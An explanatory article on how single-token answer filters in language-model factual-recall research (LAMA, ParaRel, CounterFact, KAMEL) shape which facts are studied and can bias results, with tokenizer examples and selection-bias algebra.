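# Single-token answer filters in factual recall studies and the selection bias they introduce

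## Facts, tokens and how a one-token filter can bias a result

A single-token answer filter is a rule for choosing test facts in research on how language models store and recall what they learned in training. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and the filter keeps a fact only if its answer is one token. A fact whose answer is "Paris" usually qualifies, while one whose answer is "Buenos Aires" does not. The practice began with LAMA, a 2019 benchmark of factual knowledge, and researchers still follow it in 2026. Most answers in Wikidata, the public database that supplies many of the test facts, are longer than one token, and findings about one-token answers may not hold for them.

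Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, has capital, Paris). To test whether a model knows it, they give the model the subject and relation and leave the object blank. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of this kind with one handwritten template per relation. For example, (Dante, born-in, Florence) became "Dante was born in ___", a fill-in-the-blank prompt known as a cloze prompt. The model ranked every token in a fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the blank and scored a point if Florence came first. BERT, one of the models in that study, uses the text on both sides of the blank. A GPT-type model reads only from left to right, so it gets the sentence up to the blank and has to continue it. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field,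 lists 44 datasets for testing models' factual knowledge.

### How a tokenizer splits a name

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by counting. Byte-pair encoding, a common method that *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes step by step, starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, joins the pair into a new token, adds it to the vocabulary and counts again. Frequent words soon become whole tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps every word of "taking a ride on a boat" whole, but splits "aboard" into "ab" and "oard", and "vessel" into "ves" and "sel".

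A few words make up much of any text, so a modest vocabulary can cover most of it. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), byte-pair tokenizers encode well over 90% of word-sized chunks as single tokens. Names are split more often, partly because many are rare. Most tokenizers also cut the text at word boundaries before counting which sequences are frequent, and allow a space only at the beginning of a chunk. No token can then span two words, so "United States" needs at least two tokens however often it occurs. In the entity lists of *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), the tokenizer of Qwen3-8B-Base, a recent open model, encodes Einstein, Picasso and Fibonacci as one token each, but Emily Dickinson and Beyoncé as two each. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that 87%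 of the names in a standard test collection took two or more tokens with the tokenizer of Pythia, an older family of open models, and that the median was three.

How a word is split also depends on what comes before it. A tokenizer usually treats a word with a leading space and the bare word as different strings, and it may store only one of them as a single token. In cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022, "together" is one token with a leading space but splits into "to" and "gether" without one. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) counts 5,178 such words in cl100k. Capitalization adds more forms, up to six per word in total. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that Llama-3 keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", while Gemma-2 keeps both whole. So a researcher who checks whether "Paris" is one token has to check the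 form that will follow the prompt, which normally has a leading space.

Whether a fact passes the filter can depend on which version of a model is tested. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of Togo. The version of BERT that distinguishes capitals splits the name into "To" and "go", while the version that ignores them has "togo" as one token, so a fact with Togo as its object passes the filter only for the second version.

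### Filtering, intersecting and first-token scoring

A single-token filter drops every fact whose object the model's tokenizer splits into several tokens. Studies that compare several models often keep a fact only if its object is a single token in all of their vocabularies. Petroni and colleagues did this with a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens, although BERT's own vocabulary had about 30,000 entries and another model's had about 800,000. This was reasonable, because the more candidates a model must rank, the harder it is to rank the right one first. But adding models to the comparison can only shrink the set of usable facts.

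First-token scoring keeps objects longer than one token but checks only their first token. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took the model's next predicted token as the answer, even when it was only the start of a name, such as "Wash" for Washington.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for scoring only the first token. The study measured Llama-3.1 8B's uncertainty at each token of its answers to trivia questions. Uncertainty peaked at the first token, and that one value separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. But a first token may not identify a name. "New" is a correct start for New York, New Delhi and New Zealand. In the non-Latin scripts that Sok and colleagues tested, most first tokens were single characters,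 and a Russian answer often began with one Cyrillic letter. The dataset in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) avoids this ambiguity by keeping only answers whose first token nearly identifies them and leaving out those that start with a single character. This restriction again filters which facts are studied, and together with the dataset's other requirements it left 106 prompts over 10 relations.

The appeal of one-token answers is mostly arithmetic. For an object *o* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, following a prompt *x*, the model's probability is

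P(*o* | *x*) = P(*t*₁ | *x*) × P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₖ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁).

When an answer is one token long, the researcher runs the model once, reads one position and compares one probability across candidates. The probability of a longer answer is a product with one factor per token, and each later factor depends on the tokens before it. Each extra factor lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, so comparing Paris with Buenos Aires requires some correction for length. A longer answer also takes one run per token to generate and has several positions at which an internal state might matter. With a model like BERT, the researcher must also decide how many blanks to put in the sentence and in what order the model should fill them. Petroni and colleagues argued that such settings would "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*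 (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) gives much the same reason seven years later.

Assuming that every answer is one token without checking can be worse than filtering out the longer answers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) read the model's internal state at the last token, assuming each answer was one token. Qwen2 1.5B's tokenizer had split several of the financial and medical answers, so the measurement came from the wrong position. As a result, the paper lost its support for a conclusion about the smallest model that shows the effect.

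Other researchers rejected the restriction early. *X-FACTR* (2020), a multilingual benchmark, argued that an unbiased evaluation needs to include multi-token names like "United States". *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) adds that, in practice, anyone using a model to fill in missing facts does not know the length of the answer beforehand, so cannot filter by it.

### How large the error can be

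Selection bias, in this setting, is the error of measuring something on the facts that survive a filter and taking the result to hold for all facts, when the survivors and the dropped facts differ in the thing measured. Its size follows from a line of algebra. Let *p* be the retention rate, the share of facts that survive. Let the measured quantity average *m*₁ on the kept facts and *m*₂ on the dropped ones. The true average over all facts is *p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₂, and the study reports *m*₁. The difference is

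*m*₁ − [*p m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₂] = (1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂).

Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who do not answer questionnaires. Groves and Couper (2002), in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, write it as the nonresponse rate times the difference between the means of respondents and nonrespondents.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 facts, 200 have one-token objects. A model answers 70% of those 200 correctly and 45% of the other 800, so its accuracy on the whole set is 50%. A study that tests only the one-token facts would report 70%, which is 20 percentage points too high. The table shows how this bias changes with the share of one-token facts and the accuracy gap between the two groups.

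| Share kept (*p*) | Accuracy on kept facts (*m*₁) | Accuracy on dropped facts (*m*₂) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 45% | 20 points |
| 90% | 70% | 45% | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 2% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A filter that drops 98% of the facts does not bias the estimate if the model does equally well on the dropped facts and the kept ones, although the estimate is noisier because it rests on only 20 facts. A filter that drops only a few facts can still bias the estimate if the model does much better or worse on them. In Groves and Couper's example of household spending on clothing, a survey that misses 40% of its sample is off by $10.80 if the missing people spend $27 more than the rest, while a survey that misses only 5% is off by $15 if the missing people spend $300 more.

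The low retention rates in this field are therefore only a reason to check for bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 survey studies in which the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the measured bias. It also points out that bias belongs to a particular estimate and not to a survey as a whole. The same should hold for filtering facts. The quantity *m* can be accuracy or the loss in the answer's probability when an experimenter disables some part of the model. A filter might inflate one but not the other, so evidence about bias in one does not settle whether the other is biased.

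When two groups are compared, the errors from filtering cancel if both groups lose the same share of cases and the lost cases differ from the kept ones by the same amount in each. Groves and Couper show that if the shares are unequal, the bias can be large even when that difference is the same in both groups. Losses are unequal in this way when two models with different tokenizers each have their own filtered set, or when one of two relations has mostly short objects.

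Dropped facts are much easier to check than survey nonrespondents. Nonrespondents are hard to reach, but the facts are still in the source database and anyone can run the model on them. The check can also be small. Groves and Couper calculated that following up seven nonrespondents would be enough to detect the bias in their worst case, where many people don't respond and they differ greatly from those who do. Their mildest case would take 20,408, but the bias there hardly matters.

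### Keeping only what the model gets right

Most studies of where a model stores facts also apply a second filter, keeping only the facts that the model answers correctly. This is sensible, since there is little point in trying to locate a fact the model does not know. Geva and colleagues analysed 1,209 queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, all with correct predictions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a localization study, is stricter and drops a fact if the model falls below a threshold on any of several tasks, including open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

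Avigad and colleagues use both filters to study whether retrievers, models that search a collection for passages that answer a query, favour passages containing an answer the model already predicts. They began with facts whose objects were single tokens and kept those where the model gave the right object a higher probability than an alternative. For one retriever, 15,929 of 20,000 facts passed, and they drew 1,000 of these. They say that the resulting rates apply to that set and not to factual queries in general. They have also seen the effect with multi-token answers, but only anecdotally.

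In the invented dataset, the two filters leave 140 of the 1,000 facts, which is 70% of the 200 with one-token objects. Even if the study is only meant to cover facts the model knows, those 140 are just 28% of its target, because the model also correctly answers 360 facts with longer objects. Adding the 360 back would help, but it might not allow a clean comparison between short and long answers. If longer answers are harder, the ones the model gets right probably come from more familiar facts than the short ones do, and a real difference between short and long answers could shrink or vanish among the facts that remain.

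A model can also answer correctly without recalling the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the dataset that Geva and colleagues also used. They judged that 510 were likely to rest on shortcuts, such as inferring a person's country from the sound of the name, and that 365 were unlikely to be in the model's memory because so few people look up the subject on Wikipedia. They then built separate sets for recall, shortcuts and guesses and applied causal tracing, a method that corrupts the subject in the input and restores one internal state at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. The middle layers mattered for exact recall, as earlier work had found, while late layers at the last token of the prompt played a critical role for shortcuts and guesses.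 An average over correct answers therefore depends on the mix of recall, shortcuts and guesses in the sample. A single-token filter that changes this mix would shift the apparent location of facts even if answer length itself made no difference.

### Frequency, number of answers and ease of guessing

Suppose a study does find that kept and dropped facts differ. Length is still only one suspect, because three other properties travel with it.

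The most obvious confounder of token length is the name's frequency, since tokenizers build short encodings for frequent strings. Frequency also correlates with recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in OLMo, an open model with public training data, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT did better on objects mentioned often in its training text, while mentions of the subject made no such difference. Morand and colleagues tried to separate length from frequency. They asked models to reconstruct a name from one internal state, and sorted the test names by both number of tokens and frequency in a large training corpus. Frequency was the main factor, though the two are correlated. Their task was to reproduce a name, not recall a fact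 about it, so the result does not transfer directly, but a test of length in factual recall needs the same two-way sorting.

A relation that asks for a continent has at most seven possible answers, while one that asks for a birthplace has thousands. Small answer sets tend to consist of common words, so the requirements in *Summing Up the Facts* left mostly sports, countries, cities and colours. A model that can identify only the type of answer will be right about one time in seven on continents and almost never on birthplaces.

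A relation can have many possible answers and still be easy to guess. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) notes that "Jazz" is the object of over 70% of LAMA's facts about musical genre. Always naming the relation's most frequent object gets 22% of LAMA's Wikidata facts right, compared with 32% for the best model that Petroni and colleagues tested. Small changes in wording can trigger such guessing. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) found that adding the word "a" to one prompt raised the share of facts for which BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, when "bishop" was correct for 27.3%. The subject's name can also give the answer away, as "Apple Watch" does for its maker. LAMA-UHN, a harder variant of LAMA, leaves out such facts.

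Comparing short and long answers within one relation holds the number of possible answers roughly fixed, and matching names on frequency removes much of the remaining confounding. Avigad and colleagues checked their own result within relations, but only for one-token objects. Of 91 combinations of relation and model with at least 30 examples, 84 showed the same positive association as the pooled data, so the mix of relations alone could not explain the association.

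## What the datasets and studies say they keep

Many of the facts researchers test today come from LAMA, often through datasets with other names. LAMA's one-token rule therefore limits even studies with no filter of their own.

### LAMA's sources and reasons

Petroni and colleagues took LAMA's facts from four sources and kept only those whose object is a single token. One source, Google-RE, is a corpus of about 60,000 facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia, covering five relations. Petroni and colleagues used place of birth, date of birth and place of death, and dropped the other two because most of their objects had several tokens. Dates of birth could stay only because a bare year can be a single token. The filtering left 5,527 facts, about 9% of the corpus.

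LAMA's largest source was T-REx, a collection of Wikidata facts that a program had matched to sentences in Wikipedia. It supplied 34,039 facts across 41 relations, with at most 1,000 per relation. Later datasets reuse this part of LAMA. ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge, supplied 11,458 facts, such as "birds have feathers". SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, supplied 305. The single-token rule applies only to objects. Subjects can have any number of tokens, and BERT-large, the best model in the study, did slightly better on facts with longer subjects.

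The main reason for the rule was that generating longer answers requires extra settings. Beam search, for example, builds several partial answers in parallel, and the result can depend on how many it keeps. Length normalization compensates for the drop in an answer's probability with each added token, and a repetition penalty discourages repeated phrases. Researchers have to choose these settings, so a low score could mean that the model does not know the fact or that the settings were poor. Petroni and colleagues added that generating several tokens with reliable probabilities was still an open research problem, especially for models such as BERT.

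Allowing only one-token answers was reasonable in 2019, when BERT had no standard way to fill several blanks, but it also narrowed what the results could show. One of the study's main comparisons was between BERT-large and DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia and copies an answer from the articles it finds. To keep the comparison fair, Petroni and colleagues limited DrQA to one-token answers too. DrQA's first guess was right for 37.5% of the 305 SQuAD questions and BERT-large's for 17.4%. With ten guesses each, the scores were 63.5% and 57.1%, a gap they called "remarkably small". The comparison did not test questions with longer answers, where DrQA could have copied a whole phrase while BERT had one blank to fill. Petroni and colleagues described multi-token answers as an open challenge, which later benchmarks addressed, including BEAR and Kalo and Fichtel's *KAMEL*, which covers both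 short and long names.

### From LAMA to ParaRel to CounterFact

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a dataset that tests whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. A consistent model should complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same network. ParaRel has 328 phrasings for 38 of LAMA's 41 relations.

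Elazar and colleagues filtered LAMA's T-REx facts again. To make results comparable across models, they removed every object that was not a single token in the vocabularies of all the models they tested, versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. This left 26,813 facts, about a fifth fewer than in LAMA, but the token filter did not cause all of the loss. They also dropped three poorly defined relations and some objects that did not suit their phrasings, such as "sitcom" in a relation mostly about music genres.

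Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact from ParaRel for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to test whether they could replace a fact in a model with a false one. Each of its 21,919 records takes its subject, relation and true object from a ParaRel entry, and its false object from another ParaRel fact with the same relation. Meng and colleagues describe no token filter of their own, and they did not need one because both objects had already passed Elazar and colleagues' filter. The records have 20,391 different subjects but only 749 different objects, so the average object is the answer to about 29 records.

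None of these filters was designed for GPT-type models. Petroni and colleagues left out the first GPT because its vocabulary had no capital letters, and GPT-2 because its largest version was not yet public. Most localization studies now use left-to-right models, so it matters whether the objects are still single tokens in those models' vocabularies.

RoBERTa and GPT-J both reuse GPT-2's vocabulary, so an object that is one token in RoBERTa should also be one token in the other two, as long as the filter checked the form with a leading space. Avigad and colleagues report that all 34,039 T-REx facts in LAMA also met their one-token requirement for Qwen3, which has a much newer tokenizer. This is plausible, since LAMA's objects come from a list of about 21,000 common words and Qwen3's vocabulary has around 150,000 entries.

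A model with a smaller vocabulary, such as Llama 2 with its 32,000 tokens, might split more of the objects. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a set of 21,308 false facts from ParaRel to study what models do when a text contradicts what they have learned. They kept a true fact only if GPT2-XL ranked its object first as the next token. Their causal analysis then followed one predicted token in both GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, so it covers only the first piece of any object that Llama 2's tokenizer splits. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used the first 2,000 CounterFact records with Mamba, a model with a different architecture, and with Pythia. These two models share a tokenizer that also played no part in the original filtering.

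Inheriting an old filter also excludes facts that a newer model could be tested on. Togo, for example, cannot be an object in LAMA's T-REx facts, because the cased version of BERT splits the name into more than one token. A newer model may well have a single token for "Togo", but a study that takes its facts from LAMA or CounterFact will still not include it. Researchers could recover such facts by returning to Wikidata and filtering with the newer model's tokenizer.

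### How a sample of about 1,200 facts comes about

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 CounterFact facts, drawn at random from those that passed a filter. They had GPT-2 XL continue each prompt greedily, always taking the most probable next token, and kept a fact if the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalized word. They then used all the text before the object as the prompt. They selected facts by the object's whole name but measured the probability of what they call the "correct object token". That probability averaged 27.0% on the intact prompts and 8.5% after they corrupted the subject.

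Geva and colleagues used the same procedure to get their samples for GPT-2 and GPT-J, each about 5.5% of CounterFact. If CounterFact's objects are single tokens for both models, the study's first-token scoring should rarely make a difference in these data. Such scoring matters much more for facts that have not been filtered by length.

Geva and colleagues also filtered by token when they tested whether a model's internal state for a subject contains related information. They translated that state into its 50 most likely tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words and word pieces from the paragraphs. A related name that the tokenizer splits therefore could not add to the count, however clearly the internal state pointed to it. The filter did not apply to subjects' names, and one of the paper's examples is the sprinter Pietro Mennea,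 whose name takes four tokens.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Avigad and colleagues still apply the strict filter in their November 2026 study of retrievers. For each fact, they require both the correct object and an alternative to be single tokens. They measure how strongly the model favours the correct object by subtracting the log probability of the alternative from that of the correct object. They then test whether a larger difference goes with a higher ranking for the passage that contains the correct object. It did for all eight retrievers, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52 when the passages being compared differed only in the object.

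Only the first of these measurements needs short answers. A retriever scores whole passages, so it can rank a passage about Buenos Aires as easily as one about Paris. Avigad and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction "excludes many valid multi-token answers" and that including them would require careful treatment of length.

Two other recent studies score full answers when they evaluate a model's output and first tokens when they look inside the model. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked models to list all members of 37 sets, such as the German states or the Formula 1 world champions, and compared each name in the output with the full correct name. Models left out more members when the prompt began the list out of its usual order. With several shuffled members at the start, Gemma-3 12B's score on large sets fell from 80.9% to 48.2%.

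To see how this order arises inside the model, Schrader and colleagues translated the state at each layer into a ranking of the vocabulary and looked up the first token of every name. Names that share a first token get the same rank. The researchers mainly chose names with different first tokens, but they acknowledge that some collisions may remain. Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt begin with the same word, but they are neighbours in an alphabetical list of German states, so a tie between them hardly changes the measured order. A tie matters more in the books of the Bible, another of the sets, because 1 Samuel and 1 John, as usually written, both begin with "1" but stand far apart.

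In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied facts that change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 and in 2020. They counted an answer as correct if the model's continuation contained the full name or an accepted alias. But they measured most of their interventions on the first token of each object. They left out pairs of objects that share a first token, so their analysis would exclude a player who moved from Manchester United to Manchester City.

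That exclusion is unlikely to affect all relations equally, and the study's results differ by relation. Niwa and colleagues found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes, one through the model's representation of the subject and one directly. The subject route contributed 64–75% of the combined effect for political and other positions, but only 20–46% for sports teams. If shared first tokens remove more pairs from one of these relations than from the other, the average over all facts will shift. Niwa and colleagues list language, dataset, prompt format and model size as limitations, but not the use of first tokens.

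Other researchers examine the whole answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses a dataset with both short and long objects and tracks each token of a two- or three-token answer through the layers. Sok and colleagues give the model the first token of the correct answer and count how many of its errors this fixes. They describe the method as a diagnostic because it needs the correct answer in advance, and they limit it to short answers whose first token is well defined.

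The table sorts these studies by how they treat the object.

| Rule | Study | How it works | What the authors say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | Petroni and colleagues (2019) | One token in a vocabulary shared by all tested models | Longer answers remain an open challenge |
| Strict filter | Elazar and colleagues (2021) | One token in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Makes models comparable |
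| Strict filter, inherited | Meng and colleagues (2022) | Objects taken from ParaRel | No separate token rule |
| Strict filter | Avigad and colleagues (2026) | Correct and alternative object both one token | Excludes many valid answers |
| First-token scoring | Geva and colleagues (2023) | The next token stands for the object | It may be only a prefix |
| Full answers for output, first token inside the model | Schrader and colleagues (2026) | Rank of each name's first token | Some names may collide |
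| Full answers for output, first token inside the model | Niwa and colleagues (2026) | Change in the first token's probability or score | Pairs with the same first token left out |
| Full answers | *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) | Each token tracked through the layers | Longer facts may be harder because the model must anticipate later tokens |
| Full answers | Sok and colleagues (2026) | First token supplied as a cue | Suits short answers only |

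### Whether the reasons still hold

The argument about settings is much weaker now for left-to-right models. Greedy generation has no beam size and needs no length normalization, and both Meng and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues used it to decide which facts a model knows. Full answers still require a rule for matching text. Schrader and colleagues, for example, remove quotation marks and list numbers, convert everything to lower case, and accept a name if it is at least 95% similar to the correct one. These choices can change whether a borderline answer counts as correct, but anyone can inspect such answers and judge whether the rule was reasonable, which is easier than working out how a length penalty affected a score.

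Avigad and colleagues have a better reason for the filter, because they compare the probabilities of two different objects and no correction for length is clearly right. They could still include many longer answers by pairing objects with the same number of tokens. This would not remove every effect of tokenization, since the second token of one name may be easier to predict than that of another, but it would show whether their result depends on one-token answers.

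Interventions such as causal tracing are different again, because they compare an answer with itself under different conditions. Sen Sharma and colleagues measure how much of the lost probability a restored state brings back:

[P_restored(*o*) − P_corrupted(*o*)] / [P_clean(*o*) − P_corrupted(*o*)]

Here *o* is the correct object, and the three probabilities come from the run with one state restored, the run with the wrong subject and the normal run. The formula does not require *o* to be a single token. When the answer is already known, a left-to-right model can score all the answer's tokens in one run, so using the full name adds little computation. This matters because interventions already take a lot of computation. Those of Niwa and colleagues took about 150 times as many runs per example as ordinary prediction.

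The same formula shows when the first token is enough. The probability of the full name is P(*t*₁) × *r*, where *t*₁ is the first token and *r* is the probability of the remaining tokens given *t*₁. If *r* is the same in all three runs, it cancels, and the full name gives exactly the same result as its first token. For Buenos Aires, *r* is nearly constant, because "Aires" follows "Buenos" almost automatically whatever the subject is. For New York, *r* probably changes with the subject, because the choice between "York" and "Delhi" depends on it, so a measurement that stops at "New" misses part of the recall. Computing both versions would show how often this happens.

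*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) objects more broadly, criticizing Meng and colleagues, Geva and colleagues and similar work for studying single-token outputs when real answers are free-form text. Adding names like Buenos Aires to the data would not fully answer this objection, because writing a paragraph also involves choosing when to state the fact and how to phrase it. But adding longer names is easier than studying free-form text, because they fit the same prompts and experiments, and the correct answers are already in Wikidata.

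Authors also defend narrow samples by arguing that the facts in them are typical. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* concedes that, because it selects facts strictly, its findings "primarily describe well-known relational knowledge". It still calls this a fairly general setting because much of what people know can be written as subject, relation and object. That justifies focusing on relational facts but not on well-known ones, since a fact about an obscure village is just as relational as one about Paris.

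The strict filter is easiest to defend as a first step, when a researcher wants a clean measurement before dealing with length, and harder to defend once the researcher has looked at longer answers. Avigad and colleagues had evidently looked at them, and readers would have learned more from even a small table of those results than from the remark that the same bias was seen "anecdotally".

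## Which entities and relation types the filter drops

How much a one-token rule removes depends on both the names and the tokenizer. Wiland and colleagues measured the loss on a list of 194 country names. Cased BERT splits 32% of them into several tokens, uncased BERT splits 27%, and RoBERTa splits 88%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because about 35 countries have names of more than one word, such as Saudi Arabia and Papua New Guinea, which neither BERT nor RoBERTa can store as single tokens. These names account for about 18 of the 32 percentage points that cased BERT loses. The rest of its loss comes from single words missing from its vocabulary, such as Togo. RoBERTa's 88% loss is harder to explain, because it would mean that RoBERTa also splits about 85% of the one-word names, although its vocabulary is larger than BERT's.

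### LAMA's facts in other vocabularies

Wiland and colleagues also counted how many of LAMA's facts would fail a one-token rule with two other models, RoBERTa-base and the multilingual XLM-R base. LAMA's objects are already single tokens for BERT, so these facts would be lost in addition to those Petroni and colleagues removed.

| What the question asks for | Lost with XLM-R | Lost with RoBERTa |
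|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 74.46% | 80.21% |
| Kind of thing ("instance of") | 28.85% | 67.35% |
| Capital of a country or region | 45.80% | 89.76% |
| Country or region a city is capital of | 32.05% | 81.62% |
| Official language | 30.85% | 45.13% |
| Musical instrument a person plays | 58.69% | 100.00% |
| Mean over LAMA's relations | 31.73% | 62.86% |

The two capital relations cover the same kind of fact in opposite directions. With XLM-R, the filter drops 46% of the facts when the answer is the city and 32% when the answer is the country or region. It can therefore keep a fact in one direction and drop the same fact in the other.

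These rates are percentages of facts rather than of distinct answers, so one common answer can largely determine the rate for a relation. Antarctica is the answer to 72% of LAMA's continent questions, and the filter drops 74% of those questions for XLM-R. XLM-R probably splits "Antarctica" into several tokens. If so, that one name explains nearly the whole loss, and Europe, Asia and Africa may all pass the filter.

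### The missing space

RoBERTa's high losses may come from a missing space. It shares GPT-2's vocabulary, in which many names are single tokens only when a space precedes them. BERT's tokenizer does not store spaces, and XLM-R's adds one at the start of any text, so only RoBERTa's column depends on whether the researcher enters the name with a space. Wiland and colleagues do not say whether they included one, but the 100% loss for instruments suggests they did not. A word like "guitar" nearly always follows a space in running text, so a tokenizer based on frequency counts is unlikely to store it without one.

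Other studies' counts show that RoBERTa's column is far too high for names in a sentence. If LAMA's 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts each, keep 37.14% of their facts on average, they keep at most about 15,200 facts in total (41 × 1,000 × 0.3714). But Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, kept 25,358 of LAMA's 34,039 facts, even though they required every object to be in all five vocabularies of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, BART and T5. A filter using only RoBERTa's vocabulary must keep at least as many. ParaRel's 26,813 facts also passed a filter that included RoBERTa.

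The gap also shows up within single relations. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), a study of automatically generated prompts, compared BERT and RoBERTa on the LAMA facts whose objects are single tokens for both models. RoBERTa answered 44.44% of the instrument questions correctly, so it cannot split every instrument name into several tokens. For the relation "capital of", the scores with three prompts were 81.11%, 63.33% and 28.33%. LAMA has 234 facts for this relation, and the only subset size that gives all three percentages is 180, with 146, 114 and 51 correct answers. RoBERTa therefore loses 54 of the 234 facts, or 23%, whereas Wiland and colleagues report 82%.

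The loss for instruments is still heavy. With the same handwritten prompt, BERT correctly answers 7.59% of all LAMA's instrument questions and 18.91% of those in Shin and colleagues' subset. BERT can't have more correct answers in the subset than in the full set, so if both were scored the same way, the subset holds at most 0.0759 / 0.1891, or 40%, of the instrument facts. RoBERTa therefore loses at least 60% of these facts, about as many as XLM-R.

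Adding the space reduces RoBERTa's loss of LAMA facts from 63% to at most 26%, although the first figure is an average over relations and the second is a share of all facts. The missing space probably also inflates the 88% for country names, but these counts are not enough to tell by how much. The BERT and XLM-R figures need no correction.

### KAMEL's count of tokens per answer

Kalo and Fichtel's report that LAMA's objects average 2.87 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer is also hard to believe. Rakotonirina and colleagues' count implies that GPT-2 splits at most 25.5% of these objects. If the other 74.5% have one token each, the split ones must average (2.87 − 0.745) / 0.255, or more than eight tokens. But LAMA's objects are all common enough to be single tokens for BERT, and such words do not break into eight pieces.

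A missing leading space alone would not explain the average of 2.87 tokens. Even if GPT-2 split 63% of the objects, the split objects would have to average about four tokens, which is a lot for words like "piano". Kalo and Fichtel may also have counted the percent sign that they put after each answer to mark its end. Without it, the overall average would be 1.87, and at a 63% split rate the split objects would average 2.4 tokens, which is plausible for words without a leading space. This is a guess, since they do not describe how they counted.

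KAMEL's own answers average 4.86 tokens by the same count, and this average may be too high for the same reasons. The difference of about two tokens between the datasets is more reliable than either average, because much of the error should cancel.

### What returns without the rule

LAMA no longer contains the facts that the original BERT filter removed, so it can't be used to measure how many there were. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* gives a better estimate with WD-Known, a random sample of Wikidata for the same 41 relations, with up to 100,000 subjects per relation and objects of any length. Of its 3,992,386 facts, 1,892,495 (47%) have objects of more than one token.

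The filter probably removes a much larger share of distinct names than of facts, because a short common name such as "France" can be the answer to thousands of questions. WD-Known averages 17,300 distinct objects per relation, compared with 150 in LAMA. BERT's vocabulary has only about 29,000 tokens, many of which are ordinary words or word pieces.

The 47% is also likely to be an underestimate for Wikidata as a whole, because LAMA's relations tend to have short answers. The answer is a place for 17 of the 41 relations, a company or other organisation for seven, and a language for five. For most of the rest, it is a category, such as a religion or an occupation. None normally has a date, a quantity or the title of a work as its answer, and only "named after" regularly has people as answers.

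KAMEL covers 234 relations. Its additions include a team's head coach, a person's teacher, the work in which a character appears, the number of children someone has and the year someone died. Kalo and Fichtel observe that the answers to LAMA's geographic questions are often countries or large, well-known cities, while KAMEL's can be villages and small municipalities. Most of KAMEL's questions about shared borders concern municipalities, many of them tiny.

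KAMEL's test set has 46,800 questions, 200 for each relation, and 4,296 of them have more than one correct answer. Each object has 3.19 accepted names on average, so "USA" counts as well as "United States of America". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for KAMEL* lists only 100 test questions per relation, so the size may depend on the version.

Dropping the token rule explains only part of this variety. Kalo and Fichtel also used a newer tool to match Wikidata facts to the full English Wikipedia, which gave them 1,493 relations to choose from. By their count, T-REx, LAMA's source, had 371. Some of KAMEL's new relations would mostly pass a one-token filter anyway. For example, the rank of a biological group is usually a word like "species" or "genus".

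For KAMEL, Kalo and Fichtel left out mass, length and area because the right number depends on the unit, and they reduced all dates to years. The remaining quantities are whole numbers, such as the number of seasons of a television series or tracks at a railway station.

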